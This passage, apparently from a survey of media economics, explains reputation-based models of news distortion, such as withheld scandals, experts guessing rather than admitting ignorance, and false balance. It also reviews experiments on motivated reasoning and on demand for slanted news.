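or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows this share for π = 0.7.

| Reputation λ | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.5 | μ close to 1 |
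|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 14% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 80% | 100% |

More checking thus makes the newspaper less informative, the opposite of its effect in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. In their model, readers may learn the truth whichever report the source makes, but this newspaper can avoid the check by publishing nothing, so a higher μ only makes publishing riskier. A newspaper with a better reputation also stays silent more often. If readers expect a newspaper with a reputation of 0.9 to publish everything, a confirmed scandal raises its reputation only to 0.93, while a refuted one still reduces it to zero.

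Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez give the Lewinsky scandal as an example. In January 1998, Newsweek held back a story that its reporter Michael Isikoff had pursued for nearly a year. The Drudge Report, a much less prestigious website, published it instead. Mark Whitaker, who was an editor at Newsweek, later said that an error could have been "a mortal blow" to the magazine's reputation.

The example fits the model, but a newspaper that cared only about its readers might also have waited. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez show that if a false accusation harms readers more than a missed scandal does, readers are better off when newspapers withhold weakly supported stories. Another difficulty for the model is that the most prestigious American newspapers publish many scandals and win many Pulitzer Prizes for this reporting. The researchers suggest that these newspapers have better sources or receive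 more tips, either of which could outweigh their greater caution.

Competition makes newspapers withhold less news because readers may learn the truth anyway. Suppose readers learn the truth half the time if a newspaper publishes. A newspaper with a reputation of λ = 0.3 will publish all its evidence only if readers would learn the truth at least 9 percent of the time without its story. For a newspaper with a reputation of 0.9, the threshold is 20 percent.

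### Refusing to say "I don't know"

*I Don't Know* (2020), by Backus and Little, is about experts who advise political decision makers on questions that may be unanswerable. Competent experts learn the truth whenever a question is answerable, and incompetent experts never do. Experts know whether they are competent, so a competent expert who finds no answer can infer that the question is unanswerable, while an incompetent expert cannot tell whether it is unanswerable or just too hard for her.

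Suppose 30 percent of experts are competent, half of all questions are answerable, and everyone assigns R a prior probability of 0.65. If all experts were honest, incompetent experts would always say "I don't know" and competent ones would say it half the time. Admitting ignorance would therefore lower an expert's reputation from 0.30 to 0.18, while a correct answer would prove she was competent.

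Checking the expert's answer does not make her admit ignorance. A competent expert facing an impossible question knows no more about R than an incompetent one, and Backus and Little assume that experts in the same position behave alike. A wrong answer therefore shows only that she had no information, as saying "I don't know" would have. Her reputation falls to 0.18 in both cases, but a guess may be right. In the example's equilibrium, every expert without an answer guesses, choosing R about 70 percent of the time, and expects a reputation of 0.28.

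Now suppose that the decision maker never learns the answer but does find out whether the question was answerable. A competent expert who claims to know the answer to an unanswerable question is certain to be caught. If she admits ignorance, the decision maker will see that she had a good reason, so she tells the truth.

An incompetent expert takes a risk whether she guesses or admits ignorance. She reveals her incompetence if she admits ignorance about a question that turns out to be answerable, or if she guesses at one that turns out to be unanswerable. With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which half of incompetent experts guess and half admit ignorance. If the decision maker checks both the answer and whether the question was answerable, the share who guess falls to about 30 percent. Checking the answer helps only when combined with checking whether the question was answerable.

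Other specialists can sometimes judge whether the data needed to answer a question exist, even if they don't know the answer. But their judgment may be unreliable, especially if they too have a reputation for knowing things. A specialist who has confidently answered similar questions may be reluctant to say that those questions were impossible to answer.

### Avoiding a true statement that looks biased

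Experts may also worry about appearing biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist advising a policy maker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also oppose affirmative action, so her honest advice would make the policy maker more likely to think she is racist and ignore her in future. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong.

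In Morris's model, an adviser gets a signal about which of two equally likely states is true. A good adviser wants the same decision as the policy maker. A biased adviser always wants to push the decision in one direction, and everyone knows which direction that is. The policy maker hears the advice, chooses a policy and then learns the truth. The same adviser then advises on a second, unrelated question, where her influence depends on her reputation for being unbiased.

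Suppose the policy maker is initially 80 percent sure that the adviser is unbiased, and the adviser's signals are right 70 percent of the time. Unbiased advisers report their signals honestly, while biased ones always oppose affirmative action.

| Advice | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 1 | 1 |
| Oppose | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The adviser's reputation for being unbiased starts at 0.80. It falls if she opposes the policy, even when the facts prove her right, because a biased adviser would have given the same advice. It rises if she supports the policy, even when she is wrong. She therefore still has a reason to lie even if the truth later comes out.

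A good adviser weighs this loss of reputation against the harm that false advice would do now. If future advice matters much more to her, she supports the policy even when her evidence is against it. Opposing it then becomes an even stronger sign of bias, so biased advisers also become more reluctant to oppose it. Morris proves that if the future matters enough, the advice conveys no information. The good adviser also fails to show that she is unbiased, because both types give the same advice.

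In the example, however, honesty remains an equilibrium unless the second decision is more than about 33 times as important to the good adviser as the first. This is because a lower reputation reduces her influence only a little, while lying now does a lot of harm. The argument is more convincing for someone who will advise on many later questions, or whose job depends on not seeming biased.

A policy maker's suspicion can also discourage biased advisers from giving biased advice and help the policy maker identify them. Morris finds that either benefit may outweigh the loss of honest advice. An adviser who could prove what evidence she had seen would have no need to lie, so the problem arises more with expert judgment than with documented facts.

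### Giving both sides equal weight

Morris's adviser knows which side will make her look biased. A journalist covering a political dispute may face suspicion from both directions. Shapiro (2016), in *Special Interests and the Media*, shows how this can lead her to report a controversy where the evidence is clear. (The author is the Jesse Shapiro of the original reputation model.)

A voter wants to know which of two equally likely states is true, for example whether human activity is warming the climate. The evidence may clearly support one side, or there may be facts on both sides. Two interest groups favour opposite answers. A group with no facts on its side can pay to produce a claim that the voter cannot distinguish from a fact. A leaked 1998 plan from the American Petroleum Institute included recruiting and training five independent scientists to speak to the media.

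Journalists are honest, captured or strategic. Honest ones report the facts, and captured ones report only their own side's case. Strategic ones want the voter to believe they are not captured, because the voter will pay less for future reports from a captured journalist. A captured journalist never presents both sides, so a strategic journalist proves she is not captured by presenting both whenever an interest group gives her something to quote.

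Suppose that the evidence is clear 90 percent of the time, and that 80 percent of journalists are strategic, 10 percent honest and 10 percent captured. Without the interest groups, only 9 percent of stories would present both sides, and a one-sided story would make the voter 95 percent sure of its conclusion. With them, a group always produces a claim when the evidence is against it, as long as the claim costs less than about 24 percent of what the group would gain if policy moved from one extreme to the other. Then 81 percent of stories present both sides and leave the voter 50 percent sure of each, and even a one-sided story makes her only 74 percent sure.

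Better science can make the distortion worse. When the evidence is usually clear, one-sided reports are more convincing, so the side they would hurt has more reason to prevent them. Learning the truth does not help the voter detect a strategic journalist, because a story that presents both sides still shows that its author was not captured.

Shapiro suggests that journalists should disclose their politics. If a reporter disclosed a record of voting Republican, few people would suspect her of working for Greenpeace, so she could report the evidence for climate change without quoting a sceptic. If her evidence pointed the other way, she would still have a reason to give both sides. Many newsrooms forbid such disclosure, and the New York Times has warned its staff that others might mistake a family member's bumper sticker for their own.

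The coverage Shapiro wants to explain was common. He cites Boykoff's finding that from 1995 to 2004, 69 percent of American television news reports on human-caused climate change gave the two sides roughly equal attention. The New York Times routinely quoted the Tobacco Institute in stories on smoking and cancer until 1979, though by then its editors must have had little doubt about the science.

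These cases show that journalists presented both sides of questions on which scientists largely agreed, but are weaker evidence of why they did so. Journalists may have thought controversy would entertain readers, or may have been unsure of the evidence. Shapiro accepts that these explanations matter and calls the evidence only suggestive. He also thinks the model goes too far in predicting that voters will often learn nothing, since Americans eventually accepted that smoking causes cancer.

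### Which distortions depend on readers' priors

A simple test is to suppose that readers think both answers equally likely. Slant toward the prior then disappears, but the other distortions remain.

| Model | What readers doubt | Distortion | If readers lean neither way | If readers always learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Competence | Reporting the expected answer | None | None |
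| Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez | Competence | Withholding scandals | Remains | None, if they learn it even when nothing appears |
| Backus and Little | Competence | Guessing | Remains | Remains |
| Morris | Motives, in one direction | Avoiding the suspect answer | Remains | Remains |
| Shapiro | Motives, in either direction | Reporting both sides | Remains | Remains |

All five models still depend on what readers believe about the source. In Morris's example, the adviser would have no reason to lie if the policy maker were certain she was unbiased.

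Readers' priors about the question can strengthen or weaken some of these distortions. A newspaper suppresses more scandals if readers think scandals are rare, because ordinary news then both matches their expectations and avoids a check. If readers think a scandal is likely, these two motives conflict. In the example with λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, the motives roughly balance when readers give the scandal a probability between about 0.53 and 0.66, and a normal newspaper reports honestly. Above that range, it starts to publish scandals without evidence. For an expert who will not admit ignorance, the prior affects only which answer she guesses.

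In Shapiro's model, a prior that favours one side makes that side's interest group more active, and voters never see a report that fully contradicts what they expected. The coverage then looks slanted toward the prior, although the journalist is only trying to seem independent. So evidence that news fits its readers' beliefs does not prove that the source was trying to match them.

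## How trust develops when readers measure sources against their own reasoning

Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 model is essentially static. It explains how a reader judges a source on one question, but not how her trust builds up over years of reading or why two readers' trust should keep drifting apart. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) model a reader who faces a long series of issues and never learns the truth about any of them. She wants only accurate beliefs, and she judges each source by how closely its reports match conclusions she has reached on her own. If those conclusions have a slight political lean that she doesn't know about, she can end up trusting a slanted source more than an accurate one.

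### The reader's yardstick

In this model the truth about an issue, ω, is a number rather than a choice between R and L. One issue might be how well masks stop a disease from spreading, and another how much fraud there was in an election. Each issue also has a political valence, v, the answer that best suits conservatives. The answer that best suits liberals is −v. The valence is low for masks, because conservatives tend to think masks do little, and high for election fraud. Truth and valence are unrelated, so neither side is right more often than the other.

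Before she reads anything, the reader forms a rough view, x, from logic, memory or experience. On masks, she might think about how droplets travel, or recall which of her friends fell ill. She then sees the source's report, s. With every quantity rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,

x = aω + bv + noise

s = αω + βv + noise.

The accuracy of a reader's reasoning, a, is its correlation with the truth, and its bias, b, is its correlation with the valence. The source's accuracy, α, and bias, β, are defined the same way. A source with α = 1 is always right, and one with β = 1 always repeats the conservative position. Since α² + β² cannot exceed 1, a heavily slanted source cannot also be very accurate.

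The reader knows that her reasoning is noisy, and in the simplest version of the model she knows exactly how noisy it is. Her only mistake is being certain that her reasoning is unbiased (b = 0). Gentzkow and colleagues support this assumption with psychological research showing that people engage in motivated reasoning, remember selectively, and fail to notice these biases in themselves.

### The trust formula

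After enough issues, the reader knows the correlation between the source's reports and her own views. The two have only truth and valence in common, so this correlation is

ρ = aα + bβ.

She thinks the second term is zero. She therefore credits the whole correlation to the source's accuracy and divides by a to find it. Her trust, meaning her long-run estimate of α, is

ρ/a = α + (b/a)β.

Gentzkow and colleagues obtain the same formula for readers who use one source at a time and do not know the valence of the issues.

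The table applies it to two sources. One is unbiased and has an accuracy of 0.6. The other leans heavily to the right and is half as accurate.

| Reader | Trust in slanted source (α = 0.3, β = 0.8) | Trust in unbiased source (α = 0.6, β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (a = 0.1, b = 0) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Slightly conservative (a = 0.1, b = 0.05) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Slightly liberal (a = 0.1, b = −0.05) | −0.1 | 0.6 |
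| Slightly conservative, better reasoning (a = 0.5, b = 0.05) | 0.38 | 0.6 |

The slightly conservative reader prefers the slanted source, while the slightly liberal reader considers it a little worse than useless and would give its left-leaning mirror image a trust of 0.7. This gap is much wider than in the segmented equilibrium of the 2006 model, where each group thought the other's source was only about six percentage points less accurate than its own. It is also closer to survey findings. In a 2020 Pew survey that Gentzkow and colleagues cite, 75 percent of conservative Republicans trusted Fox News and 77 percent of liberal Democrats distrusted it.

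The paper's formula assumes that |α| + |β| is at most 1 and that b is no larger than a, which together ensure that trust never exceeds 1. The slanted source doesn't meet the first condition, since 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, but the trust it earns is still below 1, so the formula still applies.

### Why weak reasoning magnifies a small bias

The conservative reader's views have a correlation of 0.07 with the slanted source's reports and 0.06 with the unbiased source's. She knows her own views are so noisy that even a perfect source would reach only 0.1, so she interprets the difference of 0.01 as a difference of 0.1 in accuracy. A reader with a = 0.5 and the same bias would expect a correlation of 0.5 with a perfect source, so the same 0.04 of correlation from sharing the slanted source's politics would barely affect her trust.

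In this model, the effect of bias depends on its ratio to accuracy. Small biases have large effects only when the reader also has little ability to work out the truth.

Misplaced trust can leave a reader with less accurate beliefs than if she had read nothing. In the model, she multiplies the source's report by her trust in it, and reads whichever source she trusts most. If she ignored the news and always guessed the average, her mean squared error would be 1. The unbiased source would reduce it to 0.64. The slanted source, which she expects to reduce it to 0.51, raises it to 1.07. Blackwell's result that information cannot hurt a reader does not apply here because it assumes she knows how the source behaves.

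Gentzkow and colleagues measure disagreement between a conservative and a liberal reader on a scale from 0 to 1, as a quarter of the average squared difference between their beliefs. Disagreement is 0.38 if the two readers in the example each follow a slanted source on their own side and the sources' other errors are independent. It is zero if both follow the unbiased source. It approaches 1 when each side has a perfectly slanted source available, no source is perfectly accurate, and a falls toward b.

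Readers who know the valence of each issue also develop an ideology. The conservative reader notices that her conclusions tend to be conservative. Since she is sure she is unbiased, she infers that conservatives tend to be right, and estimates the correlation between truth and valence as b/a = 0.5 when it is actually zero. The unbiased source now seems to lean left, with a bias of −0.35, and the right-leaning source seems to have a bias of 0.52 instead of 0.8.

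### How long the learning takes

These results hold in the long run, and the weak reasoning that magnifies the bias also slows the learning. The reader would need to follow about 80,000 issues in each source for the difference between correlations of 0.07 and 0.06 to be twice its standard error. At ten issues a day, that would take about 22 years per source. Until then, luck and her initial beliefs heavily influence which source she trusts more.

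A reader with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 would reach the same levels of trust, because the ratio is the same, and would need only about 4,300 issues per source, though a bias of 0.2 is no longer so small.

Gentzkow and colleagues simulate the early stages of learning with a perfectly accurate source and a slanted one for which α and β are both 0.5. When the biased reader's a and b are also 0.5, she and an unbiased reader quickly come to trust the accurate source, and their trust in the slanted one quickly diverges. Both changes happen more slowly when a and b are 0.2. The simulations do not cover readers who reason as poorly as the one in the example, for whom the distortion may be mostly theoretical.

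### How readers become overconfident

So far the reader has known her own accuracy. If she has to estimate it, she may overestimate it. Her views are correlated with the valence and with the reports of any accurate source. Because she believes she is unbiased, she can explain both correlations only by supposing that her views track the truth. If these correlations together are stronger than her true accuracy could produce, she concludes that she is more accurate than she is.

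With issues whose valence she knows, and one source at a time, this happens when

b²/a² > 1 − α²/(1 − β²)

for at least one source. In the example the left side is 0.25. The unbiased source with an accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.64 on the right, so it does not force her to be overconfident. An unbiased source with an accuracy above about 0.87 would. Better news can therefore make a biased reader more confident in her own judgment.

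The overconfidence may be modest. If a reader's true accuracy a is 0.100 and her bias b is 0.05, a perfectly accurate source would push her estimate of her own accuracy to at least √(a² + b²), or 0.112. But if her true accuracy were 0.01 and her bias the same, she would have to estimate her accuracy at 0.05 or more, at least five times too high. In the model, a reader never has to underrate herself, because a higher estimate of her own accuracy can always account for what she sees.

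To find out how far trust can diverge once readers are unsure of themselves, Gentzkow and colleagues assume that the reader never considers an accuracy above √(a² + b²), so that her opinion of herself stays close to the truth. They also assume that the market offers the source she would trust most. In the example, this source has an accuracy of 0.89 and a bias of 0.45. She trusts it completely. Disagreement between the conservative and the liberal reader is then

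b²/(a² + b²),

or 0.2 in the example. It is at least one half if bias is as large as accuracy, and approaches 1 as accuracy approaches zero. If bias were only a tenth of accuracy, it would be about 0.01.

The first of these assumptions is important. Suppose the conservative reader's accuracy is 0.1 but she is convinced it is 0.5. She would expect a good source to agree with her far more often than either source does, so her trust in them would be only 0.14 and 0.12. She would still prefer the slanted source, but its reports would hardly move her beliefs, and she and her liberal counterpart would disagree by only about 0.02. The distortions are largest when readers are moderately humble about their own reasoning but certain that it is neutral.

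### Reading many sources

In this model, a more varied news diet can reduce political division, leave it unchanged or make it worse, though people often propose it as a remedy.

A reader who sees every source can work out which combination of their reports best matches her own views, and she treats that combination as her news. If at least two sources have different slants, and their reports contain truth and slant but no other noise, she can weight the reports to reproduce that of the source she would trust most, even if nobody publishes it. The conservative reader in the example ends up with the same accuracy of 0.89 and bias of 0.45 as before. An honest source among the others does not prevent this, because she uses the rest to restore the slant.

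Whether this is worse than reading a single source depends on which one she would have chosen. The table compares the two habits for three noise-free sources, one unbiased and two with equal and opposite slants.

| Bias of the two slanted sources | Disagreement if each reader uses one source | Disagreement if all readers use all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 and −0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |

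When the slants are moderate, the conservative reader trusts the source on her side more than the unbiased one (0.98 against 0.89). That source's slant is stronger than the one she would choose for herself, so reading all three sources makes her views more moderate. When the slanted sources are more extreme, she trusts the one on her side less (0.79) and would read only the unbiased source, as the liberal reader would. Reading all three then creates disagreement between the two readers that did not exist before.

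Reading more sources can also narrow the gaps in how much a reader trusts each one. As she sees more sources, she has more correlations to explain and must rate her own accuracy higher. She can then infer less about which of two sources is better from a given difference in how much they agree with her. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that reading all sources never widens these gaps or strengthens her ideology, provided her initial beliefs about her own accuracy are independent of her beliefs about the sources. But the effect disappears if a single source has already raised her confidence in her own accuracy to its maximum.

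A reader with many noisy sources arrives at the same beliefs as a reader with noise-free ones, as long as the noisy sources' slants vary and their other errors are independent.

### Competition for trust

In the 2006 model, independent rivals keep a source honest because readers treat a contradiction as evidence of error. In the newer model, readers use their own biased reasoning to decide which source is right, so a rival that honestly contradicts a slanted source may lose more trust than the slanted source does.

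Gentzkow and colleagues let outlets enter the market one after another and choose their own accuracy and bias. Some readers are unbiased, and the rest are split equally between conservatives and liberals. An outlet earns more when it has more readers and when they trust it more, though each further gain in trust adds less than the last. A monopolist chooses perfect accuracy, because any slant would win trust on one side and lose it on the other, and with diminishing returns the loss would outweigh the gain. Every reader sees the same accurate news and disagreement is zero, although biased readers still underrate the outlet, giving it a trust of 0.89 in the example.

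If entry is cheap and there are enough potential entrants, outlets appear at three positions, one unbiased and one at the slant each biased group prefers. Conservatives and liberals then trust their own outlets completely. Disagreement follows the same formula as before, so in the example it rises from zero to 0.20, and a biased reader's mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.21.

Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers also move apart under competition, but their readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, whereas readers in this model want the truth and believe they have found it. The result depends on readers judging outlets only by what they publish. The model rules out the possibility that a reader discounts her favourite outlet's reports because she realises it chose its position to win the trust of people like her. It also assumes that accuracy costs nothing, so a monopolist has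 no reason to economise on reporting.

### Disagreement without bias

Even fully rational, unbiased readers may fail to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who see the same infinite series of public signals about one fixed question. If both know how often each signal occurs under each possible answer, they will eventually agree, however different their priors. But slight uncertainty about what the signals mean can prevent agreement.

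Suppose two readers both begin with a probability of 0.5 for R. The first is almost sure that r will make up 70 percent of reports if R is true and 30 percent if L is true. The second expects 71 and 29 percent. Each allows for a deviation of less than half a percentage point, and each also admits a small chance that the reports are uninformative and could show any frequency. If the share of r reports settles at 70 percent, the first reader becomes almost certain of R. The second stays at 0.5 because she expected a different share in either state and concludes that the reports are uninformative. If the share settles at 71 percent, the second becomes almost certain of R and the first stays at 0.5. From the start, each reader is nearly certain that she will learn the truth and the other will not.

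A long run of r reports can leave readers unmoved if it makes them doubt the source. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who look for traces of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but if the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

The paper proves that in every model where people are certain what signals mean, adding a vanishingly small amount of doubt can produce lasting disagreement, though only some kinds of doubt do so. In the paper's main example, where two people expect slightly different frequencies, they still come to agree if large departures from those frequencies are extremely unlikely, as under a normal distribution, but they keep disagreeing if the probability of large departures falls off more slowly. Even then, two people who would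 have agreed under certainty can hold almost identical beliefs for a long time before their beliefs diverge, so the result may matter little in practice for readers who see a limited number of reports.

Unlike this argument, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model predicts which sources a conservative or a liberal will trust, because it attributes the disagreement to a bias with a political direction.

In a third explanation, by the economists Ing-Haw Cheng and Alice Hsiaw, readers make the double-counting error described earlier. They let a report change their opinion of its source, then use that changed opinion to judge the same report. Gentzkow and colleagues contrast this mechanism with their own.

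The error makes the order of reports matter. Suppose a reader with no opinion hears r from one honest source and then l from another, each with a reputation of 0.30 and a signal accuracy of 0.7. The first report raises her belief in R to 0.79. The second now looks implausible, so she cuts its source's reputation to 0.19 before she weighs the report, and her belief falls only to 0.55. Had she heard the reports in the opposite order, she would have ended at 0.45. A reader who avoided the error would end at 0.50 either way. Two people with the same prior and the same evidence can therefore disagree about both the facts and the sources because of whom they heard first. According to Gentzkow and colleagues, however, this error does not turn small biases into large disagreements, unlike the error they study.

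### Readers who doubt their own neutrality

In Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model, the reader follows Bayes' rule except that she remains certain she is unbiased, whatever the evidence. Many people would admit to some political bias, which raises the question of whether the result still holds if the reader does too.

An extension of the model lets the reader believe that her bias is b* instead of zero. Her trust in a source becomes

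α + (bβ − b*β̂)/a,

where β̂ is her estimate of the source's bias. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that if b* is close enough to zero, her trust still rises with a source's slant toward her own side.

How accurately the conservative reader in the example must judge her own bias before she trusts the unbiased source more depends on what she knows about the slanted one. If she knows that the slanted source's bias is 0.8, her trust in it is 0.7 − 8b*, where b* is the bias she admits to. This falls below her trust in the unbiased source, 0.6, once she admits to a bias of more than 0.0125, a quarter of the true figure. If she has no idea which way the slanted source leans, her estimate of its bias will be near zero, and admitting her own bias will change her trust little. So in this example, admitting a small bias reverses her preference for the slanted source only if she can recognise slant on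 her own side.

The extension also answers only part of the objection, because the reader is now certain that her bias is b*, just as she was certain before that it was zero. She never discovers her actual bias. She could if she assumed that neither party is right more often than the other. Her views have a correlation of 0.05 with the conservative position, and under that assumption the correlation could only come from her own bias. But she would be replacing one unproven assumption with another, and one side may be right more often in some periods or on some subjects.

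Gentzkow and colleagues defend the original assumption by showing what happens when readers have no trusted standard for judging sources. A reader who sees only the sources' reports and the valence can never rule out that a source is perfectly accurate, worthless, or reporting the exact reverse of the truth. If she initially thought that sources were as likely to reverse the truth as to report it accurately, and that either party was equally likely to be right, she would learn nothing from the news however long she read it.

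In the paper's interpretation, a reader could also judge sources against what her mother, the Bible or scientists say, or against a news outlet in which she has extraordinary faith, instead of her own reasoning. The formula for trust is the same, but a and b now describe the accuracy and bias of whatever she relies on. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore expect scientific education, or making widely trusted sources more prominent, to help more than exposing people to a wider range of views.

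Learning the truth, even occasionally, would help a reader judge sources far better than any of these measures. If the reader later learned the truth about 55 or so issues covered by each source, the difference between accuracies of 0.3 and 0.6 would be twice its standard error.

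## Evidence on whether readers seek accuracy or confirmation

People tend to trust news that agrees with them. In the 2002 and 2020 Pew Research Center surveys mentioned earlier, conservatives trusted Fox News much more than liberals did. Liberals trusted National Public Radio more than conservatives did in 2002. People's choice of news sources fits this pattern. According to Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2020), 61 percent of Democrats in 2018 and 2019 named only liberal-leaning outlets among their top three news sources, and 45 percent of Republicans named only conservative-leaning ones.

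These figures do not show why people prefer like-minded sources. A conservative may watch Fox News because she has inferred from its reports that it is accurate, or because she enjoys hearing that she is right. Either way, she chooses the same channel and would probably tell a pollster that she trusts it.

Observing how audiences respond when an outlet changes its politics does little to show whether they seek accuracy or confirmation. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) point out in *The Demand for News* that viewers who like the new line may also come to think the outlet more accurate, and that the outlet may add more entertainment at the same time. Researchers therefore need situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

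### The capital punishment experiment

In their 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced it, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers had invented both studies and swapped their results for half of the students. Students rated the study that agreed with them more highly, whichever method it used. After reading both, each side reported that its original view had grown stronger.

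Koehler found in 1993 that scientists also rated research more highly when its results agreed with their own views. Both parapsychologists and their critics did this when judging research on extrasensory perception. The difference was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Koehler's defence of judging evidence by its plausibility fits this pattern. An implausible result gives a reader reason to suspect flaws she cannot see, but is little help in judging a procedure she can inspect.

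The running example reproduces the pattern in the students' ratings without assuming that readers prefer confirmation. Suppose a reader with a prior of 0.65 sees two studies by different teams, one supporting R and the other supporting L. She should think better of the team whose study supports R and worse of the other team. A reader with a prior of 0.35 should do the reverse.

However, neither reader should change her mind about R, because the two studies cancel out. If both make the double-counting error of weighing the same two studies by the revised reputations, the first reader's belief rises to 0.68 and the second's falls to 0.32. The students' stronger views therefore suggest a mistake, but one that someone who wanted only the truth could make. The change in their views is also weaker evidence than the ratings, because the students estimated it themselves.

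### One behaviour, two motives

Political scientists call reasoning toward a desired conclusion "directional motivated reasoning." Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the supposed evidence for it would look the same if people wanted the truth but trusted different sources. They call this the observational equivalence problem.

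In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change made Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans more likely to believe that humans are causing it. The beliefs of knowledgeable Republicans did not change. They may have rejected the message because it was unwelcome, or because they already had little faith in climate scientists. Even people whose beliefs shift away from a message may be seeking the truth. If a listener thinks a speaker is well informed but has interests opposed to hers, she has good reason to do the opposite of what the speaker recommends.

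Readers who seek accuracy are probably harder to distinguish from those who seek confirmation than Druckman and McGrath suggest. They treat a person's reasoning as directional if her belief about a question affects how much she trusts new evidence on it. The reader in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model judges evidence this way even though she wants only the truth.

A more direct test is to change people's goals and see whether their judgments change. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues in which people read about a 2007 American energy law. Some were told that Democrats endorsed it, some that Republicans did, and others saw no endorsement. The researchers also asked some participants to justify their party affiliation and others their position on the law. Those who had to justify their position ignored the endorsements. Participants without this instruction supported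 the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did.

This result fits both directional reasoning and laziness. People may follow a party's endorsement because it saves time, and read the facts when they have to defend a position. Druckman and McGrath add that people who had to justify their party affiliation may just have been expressing support for their side. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing* that nobody has yet manipulated these motives cleanly.

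Defenders of the older research think the critics ask too much. In reply to criticism of a meta-analysis of political bias, Ditto (2019) argues that the meta-analysis used the studies hardest to explain in Bayesian terms, and that most scientists and laypeople regard those studies as demonstrations of bias. The first point is stronger, because most people's impression of an experiment does not show what its subjects were trying to do.

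Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tested a related idea, that clever people are more biased because they are better at defending their side. In *Bayesian or biased*, they compared people's political beliefs after new information with what an unbiased Bayesian would have believed. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to that standard. This is evidence against the idea that people use their reasoning ability to defend their party, but it does not show why less analytic thinkers ended up further from the standard.

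### Messages that carry no evidence about their source

Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids the need to manipulate motives by giving people messages from which a truth-seeker could learn nothing about the source. One question states that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asks for the rate in 2016. The subject gives a guess that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then tells her either that the answer is higher than her guess or that it is lower. The message comes from "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. She estimates the probability that it came from True News and earns more for a better estimate.

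She thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess, so she should expect each source to send "higher" and "lower" equally often. Like the reader with θ = 0.5, she can learn nothing about a source from one report. A Bayesian would therefore trust both messages equally, but a Republican who wants to believe that crime rose under Obama will trust "higher" more than "lower".

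Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with about 900 Americans who preferred one party to the other. Across nine political topics, participants thought a message that favoured their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that did not. The gap was statistically clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants trusted welcome messages about 4 points more, and unwelcome ones about 5 points less, than messages on neutral questions such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. A replication a year later confirmed the results.

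Subjects also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics, by 6 points. A true message always pointed from the subject's guess toward the right answer, and a false one pointed away from it. If subjects' earlier reasoning had pulled their guesses toward what they wanted to believe, they therefore tended to find the false message more welcome. Half the subjects could revise their guesses, and they followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, which suggests that they believed the messages and were not just expressing party loyalty.

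The design depends on subjects reporting their guesses accurately. Suppose a subject answers quickly, then reconsiders when the message appears and decides that the true answer has a 54.5 percent chance, instead of 50, of lying on her party's side of her guess. If she thinks the two sources are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule she should give a welcome message a 54.5 percent chance of being true and an unwelcome one 45.5 percent, which would account for the whole 9-point gap.

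Thaler considers this possibility and finds that subjects spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). The similar times do not rule it out, because subjects could rethink the question for equally long in both cases and move toward their party each time. He also notes that if a second look at the question makes beliefs more partisan, that is close to what he means by motivated reasoning. The experiment is the best evidence that people trust welcome news for reasons other than its plausibility, but a small error in the guesses could produce an effect of this size.

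### Signing up for slanted news

Chopra and colleagues studied what readers choose, which matters more to an outlet than what they believe about it. Their two main experiments involved about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020. In the first, all participants learned that the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency, had estimated that a higher minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty but reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. Half then learned that an article in the Boston Herald had reported both figures, and the other half learned that an article had reported only the lost jobs. Both articles were real.

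Participants could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the Herald's articles on economic policy. The second experiment used a Republican health care plan, and the slanted article left out the figure that favoured Republicans. Few participants knew the newspaper well, so one example could change their opinion of it. The table compares people who learned of the slanted article with those who learned of the balanced one.

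| Voters and direction of slant | Perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups after the balanced article | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters, slant to the right | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 |
| Biden voters, slant to the left | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 |
| Trump voters, slant to the right | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 |
| Trump voters, slant to the left | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 |

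All four groups thought the slanted newsletter was less accurate. If readers cared only about accuracy, demand should have fallen in every group. If they cared only about confirmation, it should have risen where the slant matched their views. Demand fell in the two groups whose views the slant opposed, and these were the only statistically significant changes.

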